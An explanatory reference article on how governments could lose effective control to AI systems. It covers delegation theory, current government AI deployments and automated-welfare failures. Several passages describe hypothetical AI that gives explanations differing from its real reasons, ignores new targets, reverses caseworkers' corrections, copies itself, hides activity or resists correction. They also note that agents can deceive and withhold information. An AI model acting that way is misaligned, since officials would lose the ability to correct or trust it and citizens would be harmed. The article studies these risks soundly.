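# How governments could lose control to AI systems themselves, and what government expertise would still matter

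## What would it mean for a government to lose control to AI systems?

A government loses control to artificial intelligence (AI) systems when its ministers and officials keep the legal right to decide, but software determines what happens and no person can correct it. This can happen without any visible change to parliament passing budgets or ministers signing orders, while the outcomes that matter to citizens, such as who gets a pension, come from systems that they cannot check, redirect or do without. AI risk researchers use "loss of control" more generally, to mean that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is very difficult or impossible.

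The idea of a government losing control to AI systems depends on the difference between formal authority, the legal right to make a decision, and effective control, the practical ability to determine what happens. People could have one without the other long before computers. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) developed an economic theory of this difference and observed that a country's president really controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions.

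### What governments control, and how

*The autonomous power of the state* (Mann, 1984) distinguishes two senses in which a state can be powerful. Despotic power is the range of things a ruling elite can do without routine negotiation with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the capacity to reach into society and carry out decisions across the whole territory. Mann, a sociologist, illustrates the difference with the Red Queen, who can shout "off with his head" and get her wish if the person is at hand, but has trouble reaching subjects who are out of sight. A modern democracy is nearly the reverse. Its leaders cannot have someone beheaded at will, but the state taxes wages at source, which no state could do before about 1850, keeps records on everyone, and pays the pensions and allowances on which many people live.

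States can be strong or weak in each of the two kinds of power, which gives four types. Feudal states are weak in both, and authoritarian states are strong in both. Imperial states can command freely but have limited reach without help from other powerful groups. Contemporary democracies come closest to the type Mann called bureaucratic. He wrote that a bureaucracy "cannot set its own goals"; groups outside the state decide the aims, and the state's machinery enforces them.

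Infrastructural power grew through techniques such as literacy, coinage, standard weights and measures, better roads and the telegraph. AI may well extend it further for a government that can check and correct its systems. But unlike a telegraph, which transmits a decision without changing it, an AI system that assesses claims or drafts orders makes choices along the way, so a government can no longer safely assume that its machinery has no goals of its own. The government could then keep every power of command and still find that its commands are not carried out as it intended.

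### Ministers, departments and software

Governments already face a milder version of this difficulty, which economists call the principal-agent problem. One party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who knows more about the task and wants something slightly different. For example, a transport minister might ask her department which rural bus routes to keep. Only the department has the passenger figures, and it prefers routes that are simple to run, while she wants to serve isolated villages. She can reject its list, but if she knows too little to draw up a better one, she will probably approve it.

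Aghion and Tirole put this into a short formula. Let B be the value to the minister of the list she would choose if she knew everything, and αB the value to her of the department's favourite, where α is above 0 and at most 1 and measures how far the two sides' wishes agree. She learns enough to choose for herself with probability E, and the department learns enough to make a proposal with probability e. Leaving aside the cost of her own effort, she can expect

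E × B + (1 − E) × e × αB.

Suppose a minister can master one question in ten and her department masters nine in ten. The department then makes the real choice 81% of the time. If its wishes are close to hers (α = 0.9), she gets about 83% of what she could have had. If they are far apart (α = 0.2), she gets about 26%. Her signature looks the same in both cases. The economists list overload and urgency among the conditions that shift control to the subordinate, and most ministers face a lot of both.

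Suppose an AI agent, meaning an AI system that plans and takes actions towards a goal with little step-by-step direction, took the department's place. If it is capable, e goes up because the agent masters more of the material, and E goes down because it produces decisions faster than a minister can study them. The outcome then depends almost entirely on α, which is harder to find out than it was with a department. The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2025) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that the usual remedies (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) might not work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. Officials care about pay and fear dismissal, and there is no obvious equivalent for software. The common law also obliges a human agent to make reasonable efforts to tell the principal the facts that matter to the job. According to Kolt, it is an open scientific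 question what an AI agent "knows" and whether it reports that accurately, and such systems can already deceive people and withhold information strategically.

AI makes some parts of oversight easier. An auditor can give a program the same case a thousand times with one detail altered, which would be impractical with a civil servant. Developers can also train agents to be uncertain about their principal's goals, so that they ask before acting, an approach Kolt thinks promising. But every question takes up some of the minister's attention, and she delegated because she was short of it.

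### Four cases that are easy to confuse

"Losing control to AI" can describe at least four situations, and they call for different remedies.

A company may control the state through its AI. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, the legal theorist Scott Veitch (2025) points to Palantir, an American data company whose chief technology officer said in 2021 that it aimed to be the "central operating system" of the federal government. If a firm achieved that and used it to steer policy, people would still be in charge, but they would be the firm's leaders rather than the officials who should be.

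A ruler may use AI to control everyone else. Officials, soldiers and citizens then lose influence to those at the top of the government, so the state itself has not lost control.

AI systems may hold effective control themselves, meaning that their behaviour determines important outcomes and no person in the government or at the supplier can correct it. Most discussion of AI "takeover" is about this case, but it could come about without a takeover, through a long series of convenient purchases.

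A government could also lose control without any AI gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that disruption is enough. One of its examples is a court swamped with AI-generated fake evidence, where the judges can no longer do their work even though no machine has taken over from them. Veitch describes a related condition, an "irresponsibility apparatus", in which autonomous systems cause harm and no institution can hold anyone to account, in dictatorships as much as in democracies. Courts have long held owners responsible for harm done by dogs and factory machines, which are not legal persons, so Veitch moves too quickly in reasoning that the law cannot reach AI agents because they are not legal persons. The harder problem is practical. When enough systems from enough suppliers act on one another, a court may be unable to work out whose system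 did the damage.

One case can gradually turn into another. If a firm believes it runs a ministry through its software but can no longer predict or correct that software, control has shifted from the firm towards the AI systems without anyone noticing.

### A working test

To tell the cases apart, this reference uses its own working test. Someone has effective control of an AI system if they can find out what it did, change its aims, overrule it in a particular case, and stop or replace it while the work still gets done.

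The last clause matters because a government that can't use its off-switch isn't in control, even if the switch works. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment*, a summary of research from a 2025 training programme in AI safety, assumes that engineers have solved the technical problem of making an AI system shut down when asked, then describes how people could still lose the ability to use the switch. Shutting down may be catastrophic once everything depends on the system and no back-up can do the same work. Or organisations that ever use their veto may lose out to rivals that never do, until the veto exists only in name.

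Imagine an agency that pays housing benefit to two million households. An AI system assesses claims, sets amounts and flags suspected fraud. By law, the minister makes the rules and can reverse any decision.

Suppose first that the supplier is in charge. The minister asks why refusals have doubled in one city, but the contract entitles her only to a summary. The company's engineers could tell her exactly why, and could change the thresholds by the afternoon if the company wished. The company therefore passes the test, and the minister fails it. Her remedies are familiar: she can renegotiate, legislate, sue, or call the chief executive before a committee.

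When a ruler uses AI to dominate everyone else, the government clearly keeps control of the AI. The president's office sees every file, rewrites the system's aims overnight, and stops payments to districts that voted against the president. Claimants, judges and members of parliament have lost a great deal, but the government has more control over the agency than before.

If the AI system itself holds control of a benefits agency, neither the minister nor the engineers can direct it. The explanations it writes for refusing claims don't match the actual causes of its decisions. Officials give it a new target, but payments keep following the old pattern. When a caseworker restores a family's benefit, the next monthly recalculation removes it again. Switching the system off would leave two million households unpaid, because the agency let its assessors go four years ago.

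In the last version, the government loses control even though every program does what its owner asked. The agency's software screens claims, the banks' software verifies accounts, and claimants use AI agents to file hundreds of thousands of appeals. Together, these programs produce a backlog that nobody chose or can clear, and no party passes the test for the process as a whole.

Three of these look much the same to the minister because, in each, she asks a question and does not get an answer she can use. They differ in whether anyone else could have given her one.

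### Did anyone have control before?

Some writers doubt that people have much control left to lose. In *The Handover*, the political theorist David Runciman (2023) argues that people have been building powerful artificial agents for centuries, in the form of states and corporations. These agents act in ways that nobody can reduce to their members' thoughts, and their blueprint works in countries as different as Denmark and South Korea. They have made people richer and longer-lived, and they have the power to kill everyone. Runciman calls the change they brought about the First Singularity, borrowing the futurists' word for a coming transformation by AI. In this view, artificial agents already run the world that AI is entering, and the pressing question is how states and corporations will interact with AI.

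In a hostile review, *David Runciman's armchair politics*, Oliver Eagleton (2023) replies that the book never properly defines "artificial" and uses it as though it meant "collective". Eagleton also denies that the state was ever that independent, arguing that it served a particular class by opening markets to investors and securing cheap labour. The complaint about the definition seems right, because outliving its members does not make a committee a machine.

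But the criticism doesn't undermine Runciman's point that states have always been at least partly human, and that thinking machines may change that. A tax office or an army has had to work through people, any of whom could refuse an order, leak it or carry it out slowly. And if Eagleton is right that identifiable groups have always steered the state, handing control to software would be a sharper break with the past than Runciman's account of a second handover suggests.

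A more practical objection is that "control" has no clear meaning, and that on any strict reading democracies never had it. One commenter on *The many paths to permanent disempowerment* gives the example of most citizens wanting a particular company to turn off a data centre. In a liberal democracy, laws and procedures prevent them from reliably making this happen, and even a large majority could not do it quickly. On this view, it is unclear what AI would take from them. Another commenter replied that a supermajority in Congress with voters behind it can probably pass a law, and that laws can do a lot.

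The objection has some support in the research literature. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed existing definitions of AI loss of control for one that policymakers could use, and found too little agreement. Chin and colleagues complain that even writers who discuss the danger at length do not first establish what control is. Governments also did not have full control to begin with. Ganesh Sitaraman's *The Secular Decline of the American State* (2025) counts fifteen dynamics that weaken the state's ability to act rationally and lawfully, deliver services, restrain private wrongdoing and reform itself. Some have been at work for decades, and Sitaraman suggests the late 1960s or early 1970s as a baseline for the decline. AI therefore cannot be blamed for every government failure after 2023, since much of the decline began earlier.

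Still, the data-centre example shows less than it appears to, because it concerns what Mann called despotic power, which democracies limit on purpose. When courts and property law block a majority, they do so under rules that people wrote and can rewrite. Loss of control to AI systems would weaken infrastructural power, the government's ability to carry out its decisions. A law could pass and a minister could sign it, but the payments or patrols would not change.

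People can notice a loss of control without defining perfect control. Chin and colleagues treat control as a matter of degree that depends on who is in control and at what level. This suggests comparing how the same officials would have done on the four-part test before and after the software was introduced, one function at a time, such as tax assessment or border checks. The comparison would cover how long it took to learn why a case was decided as it was, how many reversals lasted, and whether last year's staff could have run the service for a month. A government may do worse on benefits and better on tax, and a single verdict on whether "the state" has lost control would hide both changes.

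Chin and colleagues' definition of control is in one respect looser than the four-part test. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they hold that people might keep control of what they care about without directly controlling the AI. By this definition, a housing agency that paid the right families every month could be in control even if nobody understood its software. The agency would do worse on the four-part test, which is a fair objection to the test. But the two accounts differ less once the government wants something different, because Chin and colleagues also require that whoever is in control can reset the goals. An agency that cannot change its system's aims, or replace the system, will struggle to do that.

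### Three routes

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) draws on earlier work to distinguish passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight, from active loss, in which an AI system behaves in ways that undermine human control.

Delegating decisions is the plainest passive route to losing control. Officials give a system the power to make or carry out decisions in the government's name, and over time they lose the means to check them. This began before modern AI. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) cites an older finding that individual civil servants cede discretion to computer systems, and adds that officials may justify an action by citing a system's output, much as they have always cited a rule or a precedent. It proposes treating AI as infrastructure that has no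 role in setting the bureaucracy's direction. It is unclear whether a system that settles thousands of cases a day can avoid influencing that direction.

A government could lose control to AI advisers without delegating any power to them. A minister might read summaries written by software, choose among options it drew up and sign text it drafted, yet still legally make every decision. That minister would be in the same position as Aghion and Tirole's poorly informed principal, who approves a proposal for fear of picking something worse.

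In the active route, a government loses control to misaligned AI, meaning systems whose aims or behaviour differ from what their developers and users intend. Such a system might copy itself, hide what it is doing or resist correction, and it might not belong to any ministry. A government could then fail every part of the test without ever deciding to hand anything over. Gradual disempowerment is a slower possibility that does not require a misaligned system. In this case, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in all three.

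## How much government work do AI systems already decide?

At the end of 2026, AI systems inform and draft a lot of government work but decide fairly little of it alone. When software decides an outcome without a person, the task is usually narrow and governed by fixed rules. Several governments, most of all the United Arab Emirates (UAE), have announced much larger roles for AI, but they have yet to transfer most of the powers they announced.

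An AI system's power depends on what happens to its output. It informs when it gives facts, scores or forecasts to someone who makes the decision. It drafts when it writes a decision or a rule for a person to edit. It decides subject to approval when its output is complete and a person only has to accept it, which specialists call having a human in the loop. It decides alone when its output takes effect unless someone challenges it afterwards. These labels describe the formal arrangement, which can be misleading. An official who approves 400 cases an hour has the same legal power as one who approves four, but only nine seconds to consider each case.

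### Casework and public services

Estonia lets software award some benefits on its own. Its e-Estonia platform pays parental support and other benefits, often without citizens applying, according to Independent Media Institute's *Ready or Not, AI Government is Already Here*. The state already has the birth record and the law sets who qualifies, so the software is left with very little to judge, and a family that receives the wrong amount can point to the rule.

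Health coverage in the United States involves more judgement. Private insurers run many of the plans in Medicare, the public scheme for older Americans. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) describes how these insurers widely use algorithms to review, approve and deny coverage, sometimes against a doctor's recommendation. In December 2025 the federal agency that runs Medicare also began to reward vendors that use AI to quickly reject requests for treatment the agency considers wasteful. Schneier and Sanders do not report how often a clinician reviews a refusal, so the software's role could range from informing decisions to making them. They point out that the same technology could speed up approvals. Officials chose the aim and could change it, which is one part of effective control.

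Even simple software can hold this kind of power. In 2016 Arkansas automated its assessments of how much care to give people on Medicaid, the public scheme for those with low incomes. The new system, supplied by a contractor, abruptly cut support for vulnerable people, some of whom challenged it in federal court.

In April 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages US government buildings and much federal purchasing, announced plans to automate a million hours of work a year, according to the Independent Media Institute. It had already cut nearly 40% of its staff since October 2024. A million hours is the work of roughly 480 full-time employees, at about 2,080 hours a year each. Because the target counts only hours, the GSA could meet it by automating invoices and meeting notes without handing over any important decision. The staff cuts may matter more for control, since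 they make it harder for people to take the work back.

### The United Arab Emirates

In April 2026 the UAE's prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the federal government's sectors and services would move within two years to systems of AI agents, or "Agentic AI for autonomous execution and decision-making". According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, he described AI as an "executive partner" that would support decisions, run operations and improve services in real time. He also said the government would assess ministers and directors general partly on how fast they adopted it.

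In May, the Cabinet told each ministry and federal body to form a team under its minister or head, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. These teams carry out the change and also set the targets and indicators for judging it, so people under pressure to move quickly help decide what counts as progress.

The first four agents, which the government launched later that month, were more modest than the April announcement. As Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* describes them, all four mainly help employees do their jobs: one supports procurement teams, one helps verify data in tax audits, one finds information for customer service staff and one assists IT technicians. In August more than 100 officials attended a workshop to begin work on using agents in strategy and policy. ANI's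 *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) quotes Huda Al Hashimi, a senior official, summing up the approach as "Human leads, AI enables".

By September the programme had finished its first phase, which built skills, surveyed the government's services and tasks, and set priorities. Ministries had submitted projects, but these were to start in the next phase, according to Aletihad's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026), which carries the text of the state news agency, WAM. Senior leaders had begun to use AI themselves. *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026) reported that the federal Cabinet had launched an AI adviser. Two weeks later Abu Dhabi's Executive Council held its first meeting with an agentic AI platform, which "shaped discussion"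 of public programmes, according to The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026). Both systems inform decisions, but an adviser that shapes discussion at the top of a government may have more influence than a system that approves permits.

On 25 November the Cabinet approved a government-wide strategy and FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies will build and run their agents. The prime minister called the platform "unified, secure and sovereign" infrastructure in a statement that Al Bayan's *محمد بن راشد* (2026) printed in Arabic. The statement's Arabic term for agentic AI literally means "assistant AI", which suggests a smaller role than the English term does. The Cabinet also reviewed plans for Mira, a personal assistant that will let anyone who deals with the federal government request services in ordinary language from March 2027.

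*UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) lists the strategy's targets. The government wants to train 80,000 employees, at least halve the time needed to complete operations and develop strategies, and improve the quality and accuracy of its output by 90%. It also wants to run at least 90% of its agentic systems on secure government infrastructure. Two days after the Cabinet meeting, the government named 17 companies and other partners that would supply FedAI.

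The meaning of the 50% goal is unclear because official statements apply the figure variously to sectors, services, operations, procedures and tasks. *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* (Ata, 2026) gives the goal as moving to models "supported by" agentic AI, which might include a clerk with a good search tool. Federal bodies offer 1,633 digital services and have completed more than 308 million transactions through them, according to figures the Dubai Media Office published in September. Half of the services would be about 817, and agents running them might handle anywhere from almost none to nearly all of the transactions, depending on how busy those services are.

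The April framework, the May plan and the September review do not name any decision that an agent may take without an official's approval, or explain how a resident could get an agent's decision reversed. Health is a partial exception, because the Cabinet has approved drafting a federal law on medical AI that will cover legal liability and patients' rights. FedAI could make AI systems easier or harder to control. A government that hosts its own systems is in a better position to inspect and stop them than one that rents them from abroad. But if hundreds of services run on one platform, shutting it down because of a fault in one service would interrupt the rest.

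### Public purchasing and investment

Albania made an AI system a minister before giving it any ministerial decisions to make. Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people find services on the state's online portal. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama added it to his cabinet as minister of state for AI and said it would help rid public tenders of corruption. The presidential decree put Rama in charge of creating and running the virtual minister, so formal authority stayed with a person. An IT specialist quoted by the Independent Media Institute called Diella "just a chatbot, not an autonomous system".

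Prosecutors have since accused senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. Tirana Times (2025) reported in December 2025 that the agency's director and deputy director were under house arrest, and Albanian Daily News' *SPAK Place AKSHI Director Under House Arrest* put the number of suspect tender procedures at 12. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) summarises a later investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists. By August 2026, court proceedings had led to orders to seize more than €40 million in assets. Prosecutors had charged the two officials and two company owners but not indicted them. The suspect tenders did not cover Diella's own development.

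Whoever configures a system that screens bids can influence who wins. If officials tampered with Diella to favour a bidder, those officials, not the AI, would be in control, and investigators could handle the case like other corruption.

In November 2026 the government presented a new model for centralised purchasing and said that humans would still make the decisions. In his speech, published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama gave Diella a large supporting role. It is to assemble a file on each business from more than 40 public registers, so that firms no longer have to collect certificates. It is also to supervise the writing of technical specifications, the calculation of spending limits and the evaluation of bids. Rama said that the government was only now ready to start building the system.

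Under this model, a person could sign every contract and still leave much of the decision to Diella. If a health ministry wants ambulances and the specification requires a wheelbase that only one manufacturer offers, the evaluators may have only that manufacturer to choose from. How much people decide therefore depends heavily on whether officials can understand and rewrite the specifications. The government has said that Diella's decisions will be auditable, but as of August it had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders, IntelliNews noted.

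Rama also said that the state awarded contracts by direct negotiation, without competition, in 31% of procedures in 2012 but only 2.4% in the most recent full year. If those numbers are right, Albania made most of that improvement before Diella had any part in awarding contracts, which makes the case for AI look less urgent.

Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, has given an AI system a vote on its board. This is formal power, but not much of it. On a board with eight human members, a ninth vote changes the result only when the others split four to four. If each of them voted at random, that would happen about 27% of the time. Board members usually agree, so the true figure is probably much lower. The system is more likely to influence the fund through any analysis it gives members before they vote.

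### Writing rules

The US Department of Transportation has reportedly used AI to draft regulations. Under American law, a federal agency must normally publish a proposed rule, consider the public's comments and give reasons for the final version, which a court can strike down. A draft written by AI must go through the same steps. These steps work less well if the agency also uses AI to summarise the comments and write the replies, because officials might then see the objections only as the software summarised them.

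Legislatures have also begun to use AI. Schneier and Sanders date the first law written entirely by AI to 2023, in Brazil. Within a year the French government had built a model to help its parliament deal with amendments. By the end of 2024, 20% of the staff of US state legislatures reported using AI and another 40% were considering it. Elected members still vote in all these cases. Schneier and Sanders think the effect depends on who directs the software. A legislator who controls a trustworthy tool might rely less on lobbyists for the wording of bills, while party leaders could use AI to write their wishes into everyone's bills.

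### Courts

Judges mostly use AI to inform their rulings. A Colombian judge was the first to do so publicly, in 2023. A year later Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, began asking AI models for a second opinion on the ordinary meaning of words in statutes, and in 2025 a District of Columbia appeals court used ChatGPT to help determine what counts as common knowledge. These judges disclosed their use of AI, but Schneier and Sanders observe that a judge may have no duty to do so, so the known cases are probably a small part of the total.

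US courts have used simpler tools for longer. The Public Safety Assessment scores defendants on nine factors to predict whether they will miss court or commit another crime, and judges consult the score when they decide on bail. Brazil's Supreme Federal Court uses a program called Victor to classify incoming cases and check whether they meet the requirements for a hearing, so its sorting affects which cases the court hears.

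China's "smart courts" go further, according to the Independent Media Institute. Their software drafts documents, sorts evidence and gives judges an analysis of the case, similar past rulings and a recommended outcome. This is meant to make decisions more uniform, and it leaves judges less discretion. Judges can still depart from the recommendation. How often they do would be better evidence of who decides than the formal rule is, and the courts could count it fairly easily. Britain and Canada, by contrast, permit AI in court administration but not in formal judicial decisions.

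### Armed force

The US military's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, uses AI to classify objects on the battlefield, and suggests options for striking them. A few operators can now do in seconds what took thousands of people two decades ago. According to the Independent Media Institute, an official told *Wired* that the number of targets identified each day rose from fewer than 100 before Maven to more than 5,000 during the 2026 war with Iran.

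Formally, Maven informs or recommends, and people decide. At 5,000 targets a day, a new one appears about every 17 seconds, so ten reviewers working around the clock would have just under three minutes for each. That may be enough to confirm an empty missile launcher in a desert, but it is very little time to find out whether families are still in a city building before a strike that, unlike a benefit refusal, cannot be reversed.

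The Pentagon plans to go beyond recommendations, and has asked for $54 billion in its 2027 budget for autonomous and remotely operated systems. It is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone programmes. The target is for the command to begin work by 1 October 2027, according to an internal memo of 30 November reported in DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

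Governments meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to write a text, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026). Governments have not settled whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

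Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The Chinese wording is broader and, read literally, stricter, because someone who approves a target every few seconds is involved in the decision but may not control it.

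### Announcements and safeguards

In *Governing with agentic AI* (2026), a working group at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agrees that AI agents could bring real value to public services, but judges that "capabilities are developing faster than the governance arrangements" needed to keep them safe and trustworthy. The group's members are officials from governments in different parts of the world who work on these systems, and their view is not necessarily the OECD's.

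The examples of the UAE and Albania partly support the group's view. The UAE set its 50% target seven months before the Cabinet approved a strategy for reaching it, and Rama appointed Diella more than a year before presenting the purchasing system it is meant to serve. But both countries have transferred power more slowly than their announcements suggested, so there is still time to settle who may overrule an agent before agents make many decisions. Maven is more worrying because the US military has already used it at scale in a war.

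The table gives the formal position in each case. Where a government has only announced a power, the table marks it as planned.

| Function | Country | Degree of delegation | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parental benefits | Estonia | Decides alone, under fixed rules | The benefits authority and the courts |
| Medicare coverage | United States | Between informing and deciding | The insurer, then Medicare's appeals process |
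| GSA office work | United States | Automation planned; no specific decisions named | The agency, if it keeps enough staff |
| Federal services | UAE | Mainly assists staff; autonomous decisions planned | The responsible ministry; the main announcements give no appeal route |
| Public tenders | Albania | Informs and drafts (planned) | Procurement officials and the courts |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Kazakhstan | One vote on the board | The other board members and the state as owner |
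| Transport regulations | United States | Drafts (reported) | The department, Congress and the courts |
| Court rulings | United States, Colombia | Informs | The judge and higher courts |
| Court rulings | China | Drafts and recommends outcomes | The judge and higher courts |
| Military targeting | United States | Recommends strikes | Commanders before a strike; nobody afterwards |

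## Does control survive when officials delegate decisions to machines?

A government can delegate decisions to software and stay in control if it keeps people who can find mistakes and have the time and authority to correct them. The best-documented failures involved simple programs that did roughly what officials had set them up to do, and the errors continued long after the people harmed began to complain. The usual safeguard is to have an official approve each output, but in experiments people catch only some of a machine's mistakes and also overrule it when it is right.

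### How discretion moves

Before computers, officials who dealt with the public made a lot of policy without meaning to, by deciding how general rules applied to each person. The political scientist Michael Lipsky called these welfare workers, tax inspectors and police officers street-level bureaucrats. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes what happened to their discretion when two large Dutch agencies computerised.

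The officials who awarded student grants once had a lot of freedom. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and phoned students to ask how they were getting on. They could give a girl less than a boy on the grounds that she could sew her own clothes. In the mid-1960s their agency started using computers, at first to store records and print decisions. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it. To print a decision, the agency needed fixed categories of decision, and those categories determined what information it collected. By the early 1980s, officials who were still legally responsible for each grant mostly pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. Under a law passed in 1986, the computer decided alone, and a person looked at the case only if the student objected.

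Traffic fines changed faster. Until 1990 a police officer, a prosecutor and a judge could each ask why a driver had been speeding. After that, a camera photographed the number plate and a central agency's computer sent the fine. Under the new law, prosecutors could no longer reduce a fine if a road sign was missing.

Bovens and Zouridis argue that this discretion passed to the people who designed the systems. The designers had to turn vague legal terms into exact instructions that applied to everyone, so misreading a rule affected every case under it, not just those handled by one clerk. For instance, the designers of the student grants system built in a reading of the travel expense rules that a court later rejected.

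This had advantages. It removed informal checks by officials, such as looking out of the window to see whether an applicant came by car. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research in similar agencies which found that decisions followed the law more closely when expert systems supported them. Busch and Henriksen's *Digital discretion*, a review of 44 articles published between 1998 and early 2017, suggests that such systems can strengthen ethical and democratic values but weaken professional and relational ones, such as an official's judgement and contact with the client.

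People still held control in the Dutch agencies, because a designer could read the rules in the software and rewrite them. Systems that learn from past cases are harder to control, because their developers choose the data and the target, but nobody writes the rule that turns down a particular family. A court may therefore have no single instruction to strike out.

### Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and MiDAS

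Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's welfare agency used an automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to claim back benefits it said it had overpaid. The software took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight.

Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. The year's A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the software would infer that the student had hidden A$1,000 of income in every fortnight on benefits. The agency left it to the student to prove otherwise. Staff had previously looked into about 20,000 mismatches a year, and at its busiest the scheme sent out roughly that many letters a week.

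Lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014 that the law did not allow this kind of averaging. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled against debts calculated this way. The department did not appeal and kept raising similar debts against other people. It stopped relying on averaged income in November 2019, when the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court. By then it had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

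A royal commission condemned the Robodebt scheme in 2023, and a court approved a settlement of a further class action in June 2026. The scheme has now cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). About 125,000 people are due compensation, which the government plans to exempt from tax, as AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported.

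The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters between about 2005 and 2019. A missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could lead it to reclaim a whole year of childcare benefit, so some families owed tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 a risk-scoring model helped choose which applications staff should examine, and one of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The officials who received the highest-scoring files got no explanation of the scores.

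Journalists, a few members of parliament and the families' lawyers exposed the affair. In October 2019 the country's highest administrative court abandoned the all-or-nothing reading of the law that it had upheld for years. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. It promised each wronged family at least €30,000, and the authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

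In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system to find fraudulent claims. MiDAS treated discrepancies between a worker's records and an employer's as possible fraud and sent the worker a questionnaire, often through an online account the worker no longer used. If the worker didn't reply in time, MiDAS could issue a finding of fraud without any official reviewing the case. The penalty was four times the disputed sum, and some people faced fines as high as $100,000. The state falsely accused more than 20,000 people. It stopped the fully automated findings in 2015, as lawsuits began, and agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

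The state's own review of MiDAS cases later found that about 85% of some 40,000 fully automated fraud findings were wrong. When a person had taken some part, 44% of about 22,600 findings were still wrong. The two groups may have contained different kinds of case, so the gap does not measure exactly how much the officials helped.

None of these systems had aims of its own. People decided to average incomes, to count nationality as a sign of risk and to treat those who didn't reply as guilty. Robodebt was meant to save money, and ministers had little reason to look for faults in a scheme that seemed to be doing so. The three governments had effective control over the software and failed to use it, so these cases don't show machines taking power from officials.

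These cases do show how checking fails. Anyone with a calculator could find the flaw in Robodebt, and the department's lawyers had already warned about it, yet it took about four years to stop the scheme. A subtler fault in a system that nobody can fully read would probably last longer. These systems were also easier to stop because all three mainly took money from people. A government can stop chasing false debts overnight without anyone going hungry, but people could go hungry if it suddenly shut down a system that pays their benefits.

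### What a person in the loop catches

Spatola (2026) observes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a human in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard for AI in US government. The idea is popular elsewhere too. Green (2021) reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 stress that officials must have discretion to depart from the machine's advice, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that people can't reliably provide this oversight, and that the policies make matters worse by letting agencies adopt flawed algorithms and letting agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. A ban on "solely" automated decisions is especially easy to get around, since an agency can satisfy it by paying someone to click "approve".

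Green's case rests largely on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when contrary evidence is available. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises some of the evidence. In a 1999 study of simulated flying, people followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked their instruments less with the automation. In a 2020 study, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI system's wrong answer. In another experiment, showing people a risk score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in those decisions.

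When Kentucky gave its judges a risk tool for bail decisions, however, they adjusted to its recommendations at first and then drifted back towards their old habits. Experiments in the Netherlands found no automation bias. The researchers gave participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence, and told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm. In a second experiment, they followed a negative prediction more readily when the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority that people often stereotype, whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert. The researchers repeated the test with civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits scandal and found neither automation bias nor a difference by ethnicity. They suggested that the scandal had made officials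 more alert to discrimination.

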